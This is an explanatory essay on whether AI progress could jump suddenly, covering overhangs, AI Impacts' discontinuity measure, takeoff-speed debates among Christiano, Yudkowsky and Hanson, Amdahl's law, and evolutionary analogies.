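# Uneven speeds of development and sudden jumps in technological progress

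## How uneven speeds of development could make progress jump

A field may improve slowly for decades with one set of tools, then much faster once better tools arrive. Sometimes people can also apply the better tools to what was left over from the slow years, such as unsolved problems or poorly used machines. If enough was left over, a great deal of progress may then arrive at once. Researchers who try to forecast artificial intelligence have made versions of this argument about human evolution, old computers running new programs, and AI systems that do AI research. The argument has no settled name or founding text.

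Suppose a county archive holds a million pages of handwritten land records, and its clerks index 20,000 pages a year. After thirty years, 400,000 pages remain, enough to occupy the clerks for another twenty. Then the archive buys a scanner and software that reads old handwriting, which together index 100,000 pages a month. The staff can now finish the remaining pages in four months, provided they don't reserve the equipment for newly arriving records.

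A *period* here is a stretch of a technology's development that has its own tools and its own pace. The clerks' thirty years are one period and the scanner's months are another. A period can also be a stage that recurs in every cycle of development, as childhood does in every generation. *Skew* is a large difference between the speeds of improvement in two periods, about sixtyfold in this example. *Transfer* means applying gains from the faster period to the slower one. Neither "skew" nor "transfer" has this sense in general use. If there is skew but no transfer, a slow period is followed by a fast one, but the work from the slow period does not jump.

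A *bottleneck* is a step that stays slow and limits the speed of the whole process, even when other steps get faster. If a clerk has to check every scanned page by eye and can check 40,000 a year, an archive of 400,000 pages takes ten years, however fast the scanner runs.

An *overhang* is a stock of unused resources that a missing piece would suddenly make useful. The usual example is computing power. The research group AI Impacts discusses one proposed overhang in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the range of human mental abilities. Its developers would need computing power to search for a design, train a system and run it. If the search takes far more computing power than the training, and the training far more than the running, then by the time anyone finds a working design, there will be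 enough computers to run vast numbers of copies. AI Impacts doubts that this would produce a jump, because the new system would normally replace software only slightly worse than itself. An overhang matters only if the resources are idle or doing something much less useful than they could.

### Three forms of transfer

One kind of experiment applies later methods to earlier machines. For example, someone runs a modern chess program on a computer from the 1990s to see how well that computer could have played with better software. If the old machines could do far more than their owners got out of them, the same may be true of the machines now in use, and a better method could quickly improve the work of all of them.

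Testing a newer chess program on an old computer can lead people to overrate the contribution of better ideas. *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* points out that chess programs contain stored knowledge, such as tables of solved endgames and books of openings, and that programmers produced some of it on large computers. Some of the improvement on the old machine therefore comes from calculations that its owner could never have afforded.

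The archive is an example of another form, in which people apply later tools to a *backlog*, meaning work left undone because earlier tools were too slow. The gain may be large, but it comes only once because the backlog runs out. After four months the scanner has no old pages left, and the index grows only as fast as new records come in.

Transfer can also pass on what someone learns in a fast stage to the next cycle. A potter might spend forty years learning how the local clay behaves and die without telling anyone. The next potter then starts from nearly the same place, so the craft hardly improves even though each potter learns quickly. If one potter writes a manual, the successor can begin near where the author stopped, add to the manual and hand it on. The craft can then improve at roughly the speed at which a potter learns, for as long as there is more to find out. Human evolution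 is the best-known candidate for this pattern, with genes as the slow part and learning within a lifetime as the fast part.

A "jump" in progress can mean either a one-off gain or a lasting change of pace. Evidence that new tools can clear an old backlog doesn't show that progress will stay faster afterwards.

### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts calls an advance a *discontinuity* when it pushes some measure of progress well above what the earlier trend would have led one to expect. It gives the size in years of past progress. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* sets out the calculation. Take the last known value $y_0$ at time $t_0$, the new value $y_1$ at time $t_1$, and the earlier rate of progress $r$ per year. For a trend that rises in a straight line, the size of the discontinuity is

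$$D = \frac{y_1 - y_0}{r} - (t_1 - t_0).$$

In the group's example, a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. A new development then takes it to 800. The extra 200 units equal a hundred years of progress at the old rate, but only five years have passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years. For an exponential trend, the same calculation uses logarithms. The archive's four months equal a little under twenty years.

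AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* calls a discontinuity moderate if it is 10 to 100 years and large if it is more than 100 years. It calls a discontinuity "robust" only if it is a clear break with the past trend, rather than a high point in sparse or noisy data.

Because the calculation subtracts the elapsed time, clearing a backlog counts as a jump only to the extent that it carries the field past where the old pace would have brought it by then. If a field stands still for a century and then makes all the progress the old trend predicted for that century, the discontinuity is zero. Similarly, if the archive had closed for twenty years and then used its scanner to process the pages the clerks would have done in that time, the index would only have caught up.

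Chess shows the method on real data. The Swedish Chess Computer Association plays programs against one another and publishes their Elo ratings, a scale on which the gap between two players predicts how often one will beat the other. AI Impacts first estimated that the best rating jumped in 2007 by slightly more than five years' worth of earlier progress. *Historic trends in chess AI*, its later recount, puts the jump at four years and dates it to 2008. The estimate depends on a judgement about where the earlier trend was heading, so a difference of about a year is unsurprising for a jump this small. Both figures fall short of the ten years AI Impacts requires to record a discontinuity. The jump stood out because chess programs had otherwise improved so regularly.

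The causes of the jump are also hard to separate. The association moved some programs from a 1.2 GHz computer to a 2.4 GHz one with eight times the memory, and at the same time a new program, Deep Rybka 3, took first place. Ratings also jumped on rival lists that had kept their old hardware, so the new program must have contributed. But the jump on the Swedish list was roughly 120 points bigger than on the others, and the average program on the Swedish list also gained about 120 points. So about 120 points of the jump probably came from the new computers and the rest from the new program.

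Whether progress jumps also depends on what is measured. AI Impacts excludes cases in which a quantity rises from zero, since the first scooter of any brand would count as an infinite jump in the number of scooters of that brand. It also argues that a jump in technical performance may bring no jump in value for money. Suppose guns became a hundred times more useful once their bullets passed 500 metres per second. Makers would then spend up to nearly a hundred times more to reach that speed. Bullet speed might jump, while buyers got a far better gun at a far higher price and little more for their money. This argument is theoretical, and AI Impacts is unsure how much evidence supports it.

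### Level, rate and fast continuous change

People use "jump" for several different events, which causes a good deal of confusion. In a *jump in level*, the measured quantity rises suddenly, and the old pace may well resume afterwards. For example, the archive's index goes from 600,000 pages to a million and then nearly stops.

A *rise in the rate* changes how quickly a quantity grows without immediately changing the quantity itself. If the archive had endless shelves, the index would be no longer on the scanner's first morning than it was the night before, but from that day it would grow by 1.2 million pages a year instead of 20,000. The line would bend on a chart with one point per day. With only one point per year, the index would appear to jump, and the formula would give a discontinuity of 59 years even though the level had not jumped.

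AI Impacts uses a working rule to distinguish a single jump from the start of a faster trend. After one discontinuity, its researchers keep the old trend as their best guess, and after two in a row they accept that a faster trend has begun. Katja Grace, who writes for the group, thinks people often confuse the two. In a discussion of the early Egyptian pyramids, Grace (2020) judges that the more basic event is often a change in the growth rate, and that the jump is only the start of that change.

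Progress can also be very fast and still follow its earlier curve. If an archive enlarges its staff by a tenth every year, it will index more than a hundred times as many pages in the fiftieth year as in the first, though each year's total is only a tenth higher than the last. AI that helps to build better AI might speed up in the same gradual way. AI Impacts does not strictly count such a feedback loop as a discontinuity, because each step would be only a little quicker than the one before. But it grants that if growth became fast enough soon enough, people living through it would hardly notice the difference between the two.

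### Christiano's test for a slow takeoff

*Takeoff* means a change to much faster progress, usually in what AI can do or in the output of the world economy. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long they last. A fast takeoff takes minutes to days, a moderate one takes months or years, and a slow one takes decades or centuries. In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a test based on growth rates instead. A takeoff is slow if world output completes a doubling within some four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Likewise, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year one.

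AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* checked estimates of past world output for cases that would fail the test, where output doubled in some number of years before it had ever doubled in four times as many. It found one between 4000 and 3000 BC, when output doubled in a thousand years without ever having doubled in four thousand, and probably another in the previous six thousand years, around the beginnings of farming. Even the Industrial Revolution counts as slow under this test.

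Christiano's "slow" case is only relatively slow. Even in its slower phase, world output doubles in four years, which means growth of about 19 per cent a year. At 3 per cent a year, doubling takes more than twenty years.

A jump may also be hard to see coming. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* argues that AI could improve steadily for years while remaining too small a part of the economy to show up in total output. Christiano replied with an example in which AI does the same work as people, so total output is the sum of the two, and AI's output triples every year. Total output first doubles within a year when AI's output starts the year equal to human output, because the total then rises from two units to four. Four years earlier, AI's output was about 1 per cent of human output, and the total was about one unit. The economy therefore nearly doubled over those four years, and ordinary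 growth in human output completes the doubling, so this barely counts as a slow takeoff by the test. But AI adds only about 2 per cent to total output in the first of those years, then 7, 20 and 50 per cent, before output doubles in the fifth.

If AI grew faster than threefold a year, the same calculation would give a fast takeoff. Christiano thought when he wrote his reply that AI was growing faster than that, but he expected other factors to slow the takeoff. People and AI working together produce more than the sum of their separate outputs, which spreads the gains over earlier years. New computers also take time to build and large experiments take time to run, and because of these bottlenecks, doubling the number of researchers does not double the number of discoveries. He had still raised his probability of a fast takeoff from 30 per cent to between 40 and 50 per cent, though nearly all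 of that probability was now in worlds close to the boundary between fast and slow.

A slow takeoff might even come at an earlier date than a fast one. Raemon's *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* (2024) points out that AI helps to improve AI from early on in a smooth takeoff, but only near the end in a sharp one. Raemon prefers "smooth" and "sharp" to "slow" and "fast", which seems right, though the older terms have stuck.

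Takeoff speed can also be measured by AI's abilities instead of economic output. Tom Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* measures the time between AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, and AI that could readily automate all of them. He expected this to take about three years, with clearly superhuman AI within another year. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares such progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but dangerously steep.

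### Why forecasters care about jumps

A government or company that watches a steady trend can estimate roughly where the trend will be in five years and prepare. If ten years of progress arrive at once, it loses that time to prepare. AI Impacts connects large discontinuities with very sudden surprises, with a single moment of deployment on which a great deal depends, and with a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead big enough for one party to get its way against everybody else. How much effort these outcomes deserve depends on how likely a large discontinuity is. In 2018 the group thought a large discontinuity in AI was unlikely because it had found no convincing reason to expect AI to differ from other technologies in this respect, but it called the question open.

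If progress is fast enough, a lead can become decisive without a jump in the level of technology. In an essay for Planned Obsolescence, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra measures takeoff by how many years of progress, at the old human pace, physical technology would make in each calendar year after AI had automated the intellectual work of science. If each calendar year brings a century of progress, a country six months ahead has a lead worth fifty years at the old pace, in weapons as in everything else. Cotra thinks much of the disagreement over AI risk comes from different guesses about this number, including the disagreement over whether it is worth slowing AI down to gain a year or two to absorb the changes.

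That reasoning assumes people or machines can build new inventions about as fast as AI can design them. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) criticizes such forecasts, including Cotra's, and calls for more thought about what it would take to build the technologies they predict. If factories and mines stay slow, a six-month lead in design may be worth little more than six months.

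## The conditions under which a speed difference produces a jump

A fast process can run inside a slow one for a very long time without speeding it up. Potters who write nothing down, for example, can each learn quickly while their craft advances slowly. A small illustrative model, with invented numbers, helps to work out what has to change before the craft speeds up, and when the change would look like a jump.

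### A small model of transfer

Suppose a slow process adds $g$ units of lasting progress in every cycle. Within each cycle a fast process adds $F$ units, but most of these vanish when the cycle ends. If a share $t$ of them survives, lasting progress per cycle is

$$R = g + tF.$$

For the potters, a cycle is one working life, $g$ is the small amount the craft improves even if they pass on nothing they learn, and $F$ is what one potter learns in forty years. If $g$ is 1 and $F$ is 1,000, the craft gains 1 unit per cycle while $t$ is zero. If potters start to pass on 1 per cent of what they learn ($t = 0.01$), it gains 11 units per cycle, so progress is 11 times as fast. If they passed on everything ($t = 1$), progress would be 1,001 times as fast.

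Like the archive's scanner, a sudden rise in $t$ changes the rate of progress but not the level, so the line on the chart bends sharply without a jump. If the craft stands at 100 units when the first manual appears, it reaches 111, 122 and 133 in the next three cycles.

The level itself jumps only if somebody releases a stored stock all at once. Suppose earlier potters did write things down, and a locked chest holds a hundred notebooks, each with ten units of knowledge that the craft lacks. Opening the chest could add as much as 1,000 units, equal to 1,000 cycles of progress at the old pace, and this would be a jump however closely anyone measured it. In practice the gain would probably be much smaller, because potters who all started from the same place will mostly have learned the same things, and a hundred notebooks about the same clay may hold little more knowledge than one. Afterwards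 progress falls back to one unit per cycle, unless potters also start writing and reading manuals.

If $t$ rises slowly, there is neither a break nor a sharp bend. If it grows by one ten-thousandth per cycle, it takes a hundred cycles to reach 1 per cent, and progress per cycle is 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and so on up to 11. The pace never grows by more than 10 per cent from one cycle to the next, yet the craft ends up improving as fast as it would have after a sudden change.

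The model makes the strong assumption that $F$ is fixed. A potter who starts where the last one stopped may find that the easy discoveries have already been made, or may learn faster with better tools. Scott Alexander raises the same uncertainty in Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a summary of a long debate between Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who expects a very sudden takeoff. If a mind could improve itself, its second breakthrough might take longer than its first because it had already made the easiest one, or less time because it was now smarter.

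### Five conditions

For a speed difference to produce a sharp change, the model and its omissions point to five requirements:

1. The fast process is much faster than the slow one.
2. Little of what it gains has carried over so far.
3. Something lets much more carry over within a short time.
4. Nobody was able to exploit the gap earlier, even in part.
5. No other slow step holds back the whole.

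A jump requires a large skew. If $F$ is 10 instead of 1,000, raising $t$ from zero to 1 per cent lifts the pace only from 1 to 1.1. A jump also requires that little transfer is already taking place. If $F$ is 1,000 but a tenth of the gains already carry over, raising $t$ by another percentage point lifts the pace from 101 to 111, again by about a tenth. How little transfer is enough to weaken the jump depends on the skew. When $F$ is 1,000, the fast process contributes as much as the slow one once $t$ reaches one in a thousand. A craft that keeps half a per cent of what its members learn may look very forgetful, but it is already improving six times as fast as it would with no transfer.

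A jump can follow the removal of a non-technical barrier, such as a ban on a useful tool that people have had for years. In 2021 Christiano, who generally expects smooth progress, said a very fast takeoff was likely if people refused to use AI to speed up AI research, or were unable to for reasons unrelated to what AI can do, and then one day started using it. The capability that had built up unused would take effect all at once.

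A gap worth exploiting should not stay open for long if someone is trying to exploit it. Alexander illustrates this with an imagined company that designs better and better products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. It sells almost nothing until the chief executive notices and hires some salespeople, and then it sells millions of units almost immediately. This could only happen if the chief executive had been strangely uninterested in profit for many years. Alexander is explaining Christiano's view of human evolution, in which natural selection was not selecting for technology and so left a useful ability undeveloped. Companies that do want the result should exploit part of the gap as soon as that is profitable, so $t$ will rise in small steps.

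Even a sudden and complete opening may achieve little if something else is slow. Amdahl's law, which takes its name from the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the size of the loss. If a fraction $f$ of a job's original time goes on work that becomes $s$ times faster, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}.$$

Suppose a job takes 100 days and 90 days of the work become a hundred times faster, so that $f$ is 0.9 and $s$ is 100. The 90 days shrink to 0.9 and the other ten don't change. The job now takes 10.9 days, which is about nine times faster. Even if the tools for those 90 days of work were infinitely fast, the job would be only ten times faster. Yudkowsky has similarly argued that designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day is of little use if nearly all the remaining time goes on getting permission to sell it.

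Amdahl's law also allows a jump to happen late. If the fast tools are practically instantaneous, raising $f$ from 0.9 to 0.99 increases the speed-up from tenfold to a hundredfold. Removing the last slow step lets the whole job run at the speed of the tools, which could be a million times faster. Alexander guesses that Christiano would expect the last step to shrink before it disappears. People might still supply a thousandth of an hour of work per discovery just before they supplied none, so the final change would matter little. That seems reasonable for labour, which an employer can cut gradually, but less convincing for a compulsory waiting period or a single required signature, which may cause the same delay until somebody abolishes it.

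### Finding a faster method after a slower one

Some people think five conditions are too many. After the debate between Christiano and Yudkowsky appeared online in 2021, one commenter pointed out that people had bred faster horses for centuries, and then cars and aircraft became much faster than horses. Another argued that a jump requires only that people discover a faster way of doing something after a slower one, because the rate of progress jumps when they switch.

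Christiano agreed that some methods improve faster than others, and thought this obvious. But he pointed out that it also happens all the time in smooth trends. A method that improves faster usually starts off worse. Once it overtakes the old method, progress is quicker.

Suppose the old method performs at 100 and gains 2 points a year, while the new one performs at 10 and gains 12. After nine years both perform at 118. For someone who always uses the better method, performance rises by 2 points a year until then and by 12 points a year afterwards, but it never jumps. Both men are right in this example, because the commenter had claimed only a jump in the rate.

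The commenter then argued that a poor start makes the change more abrupt. While the new method is worse, few people invest in it, so it has plenty of room to improve when money and workers arrive. If the extra investment triples the new method's gains to 36 points a year, the pace at the crossing rises eighteenfold instead of sixfold. Christiano, who said he knew little about the case, had the impression that cars replaced horses slowly, with lots of bad cars before there were usable ones. The commenter did not find this reassuring, because the bad cars barely affected the horse trade for years, and an investor in carriages would have cared mainly about when that changed.

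Christiano allowed for exceptions, such as a new method with a very large fixed cost that nobody can avoid by accepting higher running costs. A railway tunnel is a small example, because trains can't use it until it is complete. He thought such cases were rare when the cost was large compared with the whole economy. For algorithms, he guessed that about a tenth of progress on problems people care about, measured in multiples, came from big jumps and the rest from fairly smooth improvement. The commenter replied that rare jumps can still matter most, because a few inventions have far larger effects than all the others. Both can be true, since any particular technology will probably develop smoothly if jumps are rare, but it can still make sense to prepare for an exception.

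Christiano also argues more generally that a fast process takes over when it is about as fast as the process it replaces, because if it were already much faster, it would have taken over sooner. In the model, the takeover comes when $tF$ equals $g$, and at that point progress has only doubled. The argument works well if $t$ rises gradually. But if $t$ goes from zero to 1 per cent in a single cycle, the two processes are not equally fast in any cycle, so Christiano is assuming the gradual rise that his opponents dispute. Yudkowsky did not believe that anyone could name the time when human intelligence was exactly as fast as evolution.

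### Payoff thresholds

Yudkowsky's main objection is that a small step in technology can have a huge effect. His best example is nuclear piles, as the first reactors were called. Neutrons in a pile set off reactions that release more neutrons, and the pile's behaviour depends on how many neutrons the average one leads to in the next round. If that number is 0.999, only about one neutron remains after 10,000 rounds for every 22,000 at the start. If it is 1.001, each original neutron has turned into about 22,000 over the same period. A difference of a fifth of a per cent in this number can therefore turn a reaction that dies down into one that runs away.

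He says that a nearly working nuclear pile existed about an hour before the first working one. The Wright brothers also built prototypes before the Flyer, but these were not aircraft that flew 80 per cent slower. He concludes that a predecessor may contain 95 per cent of the technology and have far less than 10 per cent of the effect.

Alexander gives an example in which the underlying growth is smooth. Suppose an AI's IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year, but nobody can measure it properly. The increase from 5 to 15 in one year results in a paper in a minor journal, while the increase from 66 to 200 in another changes everything in society. Researchers who later found the right measure could draw a perfectly regular curve through both years.

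This is a good argument against inferring practical effects directly from a technical trend, but it does not show where thresholds are or how often important technologies have them. Alexander also doubts that the nuclear comparison fits a mind that improves itself, because such a mind has nothing like the loss of neutrons. A mind that can keep finding improvements at all is already above the threshold in some sense, and the remaining question is how long each improvement takes.

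Christiano's side answers that people who can see a large payoff ahead will spend money to reach it early. Christiano argues that if it were worth raising some sum to train an AI that could take over the world, it would almost certainly have been worth raising half that sum six months earlier to train one that could only transform it. The earlier investor would collect six months of enormous profits. The benefit net of cost would then start small, as with AI Impacts' fast bullets.

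The Wright Flyer looks less sudden from this point of view. Ajeya Cotra, explaining Christiano's position during the debate, distinguished how high a machine can fly from how much it costs to travel a mile. Hardly anyone was working to increase the height, while many people were trying to lower the cost. Aircraft transformed the travel industry only after years of investment. A measure that many people are paying to improve should move more smoothly than one that hardly anyone cares about.

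Christiano explains some jumps in AI in the same way. Individual programmers had set the standard in computer Go before a large laboratory, DeepMind, entered the field and built AlphaGo, which beat a leading human player in 2016. Christiano expects fewer such jumps in fields that already receive enormous funding.

Early spending can smooth a threshold only if investors know where to spend, and Yudkowsky doubts that they do. Plenty of money was going into vehicles before 1903, but the Wrights still built one unlike the rest. A field may receive a trillion dollars while the approach that eventually works gets almost none of it. The argument from early spending is therefore strongest where investors can see the threshold and more money brings it nearer, and weakest where nobody has yet discovered which approach has one.

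### UberTool and Douglas Engelbart

Tools can also help to make better tools, so that each round of improvement speeds up the next. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints a thought experiment about this that the economist Robin Hanson published in November 2008. In it, one type of tool "aids" another if people use it to improve the other. Sometimes the aid runs in a circle, so that A helps to improve B, B helps to improve C, and C helps to improve A. When the circles are short and the aid is strong, the whole set may improve very quickly for a while, which Hanson calls a storm of mutual improvement. He thinks that most storms soon run out, and that no more than three in human history have substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

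Hanson then asks the reader to imagine being a venture capitalist. A company called UberTool has found a set of tools that seem exceptionally good at improving one another, and it wants millions of dollars to start its own rapid round of mutual improvement. It may sell a few minor patents, but it will keep its main improvements secret and use them to make its own toolmakers more productive. It plans to expand only when its costs are low enough to dominate most industries, and then, in effect, to take over the world. The gain would be so large that even a tiny chance of success might justify the investment. Hanson asks what would convince an investor that the chance was even that large.

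In terms of the model, UberTool would be filling the potters' chest in private. Even if its progress were smooth, outsiders would see a jump on the day it opened for business. Secrecy would partly replace the technical breakthrough that other versions of the argument rely on.

Yudkowsky answered that the tools would have to be an innovation on the scale of animal brains, human brains, farming or industry, and thought even farming was too low a standard. He also said he would distrust an UberTool that talked about discounted cash flow and return on investment, because people who really believed in such a plan would not act like that.

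Hanson's real-life candidate was Douglas Engelbart, an American computer researcher who was unusually early and accurate in predicting what computers would become. In 1962 he published a plan for using computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools for the mind. His team then used its own tools to develop better ones. In 1968 he showed a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco the results, which included the first mouse the public had seen, hypertext, email and video conferencing.

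But Engelbart's team displaced almost nothing. In *Friendly Teams* (2008), Hanson recalls that Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and that his team dispersed. Their tools had not made them radically productive, even at improving the tools. Hanson doubts that travelling forward in time to watch a demonstration of modern software would have helped Engelbart much. Most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small insights usually come from a large community of people who build and use the tools.

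Jumps are also less likely when progress depends on many small insights rather than a few big ones. If discoveries of equal size arrive independently, their yearly number typically varies by about the square root of the average. A field that averages four big insights a year will often have a year that is 50 per cent better or worse than usual, while one that averages 10,000 small insights will typically vary by about 1 per cent. In the second field, a single team with a brilliant idea can't get far ahead unless it can also produce the small insights faster.

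Yudkowsky thought human brains took over and Engelbart didn't because of two other factors. One was how fast a competitor's output turns into new resources for its own work, which he called "recursivity". The other was the way earlier wins help to produce later ones. Hanson was not sure what recursivity meant, and saw no reason why AIs should gain more from earlier wins than human teams with tools do.

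Amdahl's law gives one plausible way to understand the disagreement. Engelbart's tools helped people to write, find and share documents, but his engineers still thought at the usual speed. If the tools made a fifth of the team's work ten times faster, the team would work only about 22 per cent faster, which would hardly produce a jump. Yudkowsky's view requires a tool that speeds up the thinking as well.

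Engelbart's team is weak evidence because it is only one case and it ran out of money. Whether it failed also depends on what counts as failure. One reader told Hanson that Engelbart had been right, since computers were tools that improved one another, became powerful very quickly, and took over the world, although other people did most of the inventing. The example is therefore better evidence against a sudden lead for one small group than against fast progress in a whole field. Hanson expects leads to be smaller now than in the distant past because information leaks between competitors far more than it once did. Leaks also make it harder to stockpile advances in private.

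### Whether weaker systems use an overhang first

An overhang of unused computing power might produce a jump if a single insight about software made it usable. AI Impacts doubts that such a jump would happen. A related objection is that a weaker AI will arrive before a very capable one and start using the overhang, leaving little for the capable one.

One commenter thought this objection missed the point. If the weaker AI comes before the crucial insight, it can't use the spare computing power effectively, and the overhang remains. If it comes after, it has the sudden advantage itself, and the jump has just happened a little earlier.

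The dilemma is real only if the insight is useless until it is complete. Suppose the idle computers could do 1,000 units of useful work with the complete insight. If a quarter of the insight is enough for 100 units and half is enough for 300, people will put the computers to work in stages. But if even three quarters of the insight is useless, the last quarter will make all 1,000 units possible at once.

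Another participant in the discussion compared Yudkowsky's picture of AI to a steam locomotive with a missing valve. People can push it at perhaps one kilometre an hour. Once they fit the valve, it accelerates to a hundred, passing through twenty only on the way. Somebody objected that real steam engines did not develop like that. The earliest ones had enough parts to work, but they wasted most of their fuel and were useful only for pumping, and it was a long time before an engine could move even its own weight.

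The objection shows that a complete machine can still be feeble, so an overhang produces a large jump only if incomplete versions are nearly useless and the first complete version is already good. Yudkowsky's defenders answer that how good the first version is depends on physical facts about the technology. Nuclear bombs have improved enormously since 1945, but the first ones were already devastating, and prototypes need not all be equally weak. This is correct, but evidence about AI is still needed to determine whether AI would follow the same pattern.

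People sometimes misunderstand each other here because they are thinking of different curves. Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, expects new systems, built in new ways, to improve much more steeply than the old ones. His argument does not depend on one system suddenly leaping as it learns. He compares this with Google's search engine, whose quality rose very steeply between not working and working at least a little. Katja Grace replied that she usually means a gap between one system and the system before it. Steep improvement while a single system is being built matters to her only if the finished system is far better than its predecessor. Her comparison is the useful one for overhangs, since spare computers stay spare while a new system is still too poor to replace the old software. Experiments with old chess computers can measure how large a gap once existed, but not whether partial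 insights would have closed it step by step.

### Takeoff from a single unchanging process

Progress can also take off with no skew at all. Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Combinatorial Model of World Economic History*, explain the Industrial Revolution by tinkering. People modify one existing good or combine several, and now and then the result is worth keeping. A glider and an internal combustion engine, for example, make an aeroplane. If $M_t$ is the number of types of goods at time $t$ (here $t$ stands for time, and not for the share that carries over), then

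$$M_{t+1} - M_t = P\sum_{i=1}^{4} \alpha_i \binom{M_t}{i}.$$

The term in brackets is the number of ways to choose $i$ goods from those that exist. Each such combination has a fixed chance $P\alpha_i$ of yielding something valuable, and this chance is smaller for larger combinations. In practice the model only includes combinations of at most four goods.

The number of combinations grows far faster than the number of goods. Ten goods allow 385 combinations of up to four, while a hundred goods allow more than four million. Suppose, for simplicity, that each combination has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a new good in each period. People with ten goods will wait about 2,600 periods for a new one, while people with a hundred goods will get about four every period. This difference comes entirely from having more goods to combine, not from greater inventiveness or faster tools.

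Koppl and colleagues think the same process has been running for at least 200,000 years. When the chance of success, $P$, is low, the process produces a very long period in which little seems to happen and then, with certainty, a takeoff. World output per person (in 1990 prices) stayed between roughly 450 and 700 dollars before the Industrial Revolution and had passed 7,600 dollars by 2008. On this account, the time and place of the takeoff were largely accidents, whereas most explanations look for something special about England around 1800, such as its institutions, religion or attitude to commerce. Rulers who seized inventions or killed inventors would have lowered $P$ and delayed the takeoff without preventing it.

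On a chart of two thousand years, this smooth acceleration looks like a sharp bend, so the shape of a curve alone is weak evidence for transfer. Someone who thinks transfer caused a takeoff has to identify the faster process that was already running, show that its gains were going to waste, and explain what stopped the waste.

The model fits total world output from AD 1 to 2015 reasonably well, but this supports the model less than it seems to. Some of the parameters were chosen to produce the fit, and population was taken from historical estimates instead of being derived, so part of the rise in output comes from the input data. A more serious problem is that the equation for new goods leaves out population. With 100,000 goods there are about four billion billion ways to choose four of them, and somebody has to try a combination before it can succeed. At some point progress must become limited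 by how many tinkerers there are and how fast they can work.

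## What human evolution shows

The human and chimpanzee lines separated only a few million years ago, and only one has produced cities, vaccines and computers. People who expect AI to improve suddenly often point to this gap. It is also the clearest proposed case of skew followed by transfer. Most of what animals learned seems to have been wasted, and culture is the obvious candidate for what changed that.

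### Pope's account of genes, lifetimes and culture

The AI researcher Quintin Pope argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) that human history gives no reason to expect a "sharp left turn" in AI. The term refers to a hypothetical point at which an AI's abilities suddenly start to grow much faster. To make his argument, Pope has to explain why humans went through something similar.

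In Pope's account, genetic evolution is a slow *outer process*, and learning within a lifetime is a fast *inner process* that runs from start to finish inside each step of the outer one. In most animal species, the members of each generation learn all their lives, and their brains together make many billions of small adjustments. When they die, everything they have learned is lost. Only a slight shift in the mix of genes remains, because some animals left more offspring than others.

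Humans add one step by teaching the young some of what they know before they die. The young then learn from better material than their parents had, and have more to pass on.

Pope assumes that a brain makes at least two updates per second and that a generation lasts 20 years, or about 631 million seconds. One brain therefore makes about 1.26 billion updates per generation (Pope gives 1.2 billion), while genes are updated once. If only one part in 10,000 of what people learn becomes a lasting part of culture, that leaves about 126,000 cultural updates per generation. Pope rounds this down and concludes that culture advances about 100,000 times faster than genes. The arithmetic is correct, and counting only sixteen waking hours a day would still give about 84,000.

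On this view, individual brains had been improving smoothly for a long time and did not need to improve abruptly. The improvement made little difference while people's knowledge was lost when they died. The brain's existing speed began to matter once people could pass on a meaningful share of what they knew.

### What the arithmetic leaves out

Pope's numbers fit the earlier model of the potters, with $g$ equal to 1, $F$ equal to 1.26 billion and $t$ equal to one in 10,000. But with these values of $g$ and $F$, culture would match the genes if people kept just one part in 1.26 billion of what they learned, which is surprisingly little. If they kept one part in a million, culture would be about 1,260 times as fast. Young chimpanzees that learn tool use from their elders may well keep that much, so the same calculation implies that chimpanzee technology should also advance much faster than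 chimpanzee genes.

The number of updates is a poor measure of progress, because most of what a brain learns, such as how to walk or whose face is whose, every other brain of its kind learns too. Even when a mother teaches her child something useful, she is usually replacing knowledge that will be lost when she dies, which keeps the stock of knowledge from shrinking but doesn't add to it. If people pass on one part in 10,000 of what they learn, and only one part in 100,000 of that is new to the group, then culture gains about one new update per generation, which is no faster than the genes.

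Perreault (2012), in *The Pace of Cultural Evolution*, tested the difference in speed on real objects. Perreault collected 573 rates of change from the archaeological literature, for things like the width of stone points, the thickness of pots and the length of houses. He compared them with 503 rates of change in the bodies of living and fossil animals. The unit was the darwin. If a trait goes from size $x_1$ to size $x_2$ in $\Delta t$ million years, its rate in darwins is

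$$d = \frac{\ln x_2 - \ln x_1}{\Delta t}.$$

Technologies and animals both appear to change faster over short intervals, because over long ones a trait often reverses direction or levels off. Perreault therefore compared them over equal intervals. Over one year, technologies typically changed about 1.5 times as fast as animals. Over a thousand years, they changed 5.7 times as fast, which amounts to a change of 42 per cent compared with 6 per cent. But many of the animals breed much faster than people. When Perreault measured change per generation instead and left out the fossils, culture changed roughly 40 times as fast in his fitted model.

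Perreault's figure of 40 is far below Pope's 100,000, but the two measure different things. A pot can get thicker, for example, without anyone learning anything. The archaeological record probably also misses some of the fastest cultural changes, because they look just like the arrival of a new population. Perreault's result supports the claim that culture changes faster than genes, but not the size of Pope's figure.

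### What other animals pass on

Pope's argument also requires that nearly all learning was wasted before humans evolved, which one critic considers speculative at best. Passing on learning is so useful that many ways of doing it have evolved. Young animals imitate their parents. Mothers influence their young through hormones and conditions in the womb, and pass on useful microbes. Beavers leave dams behind. Monkeys also have a lot of brain tissue that seems suited to copying. In parts of a monkey's cortex, about a tenth of the neurons respond both when the monkey performs a hand action and when it sees another do the same. If animals could already pass on so much, it is odd that such a large benefit went unused.

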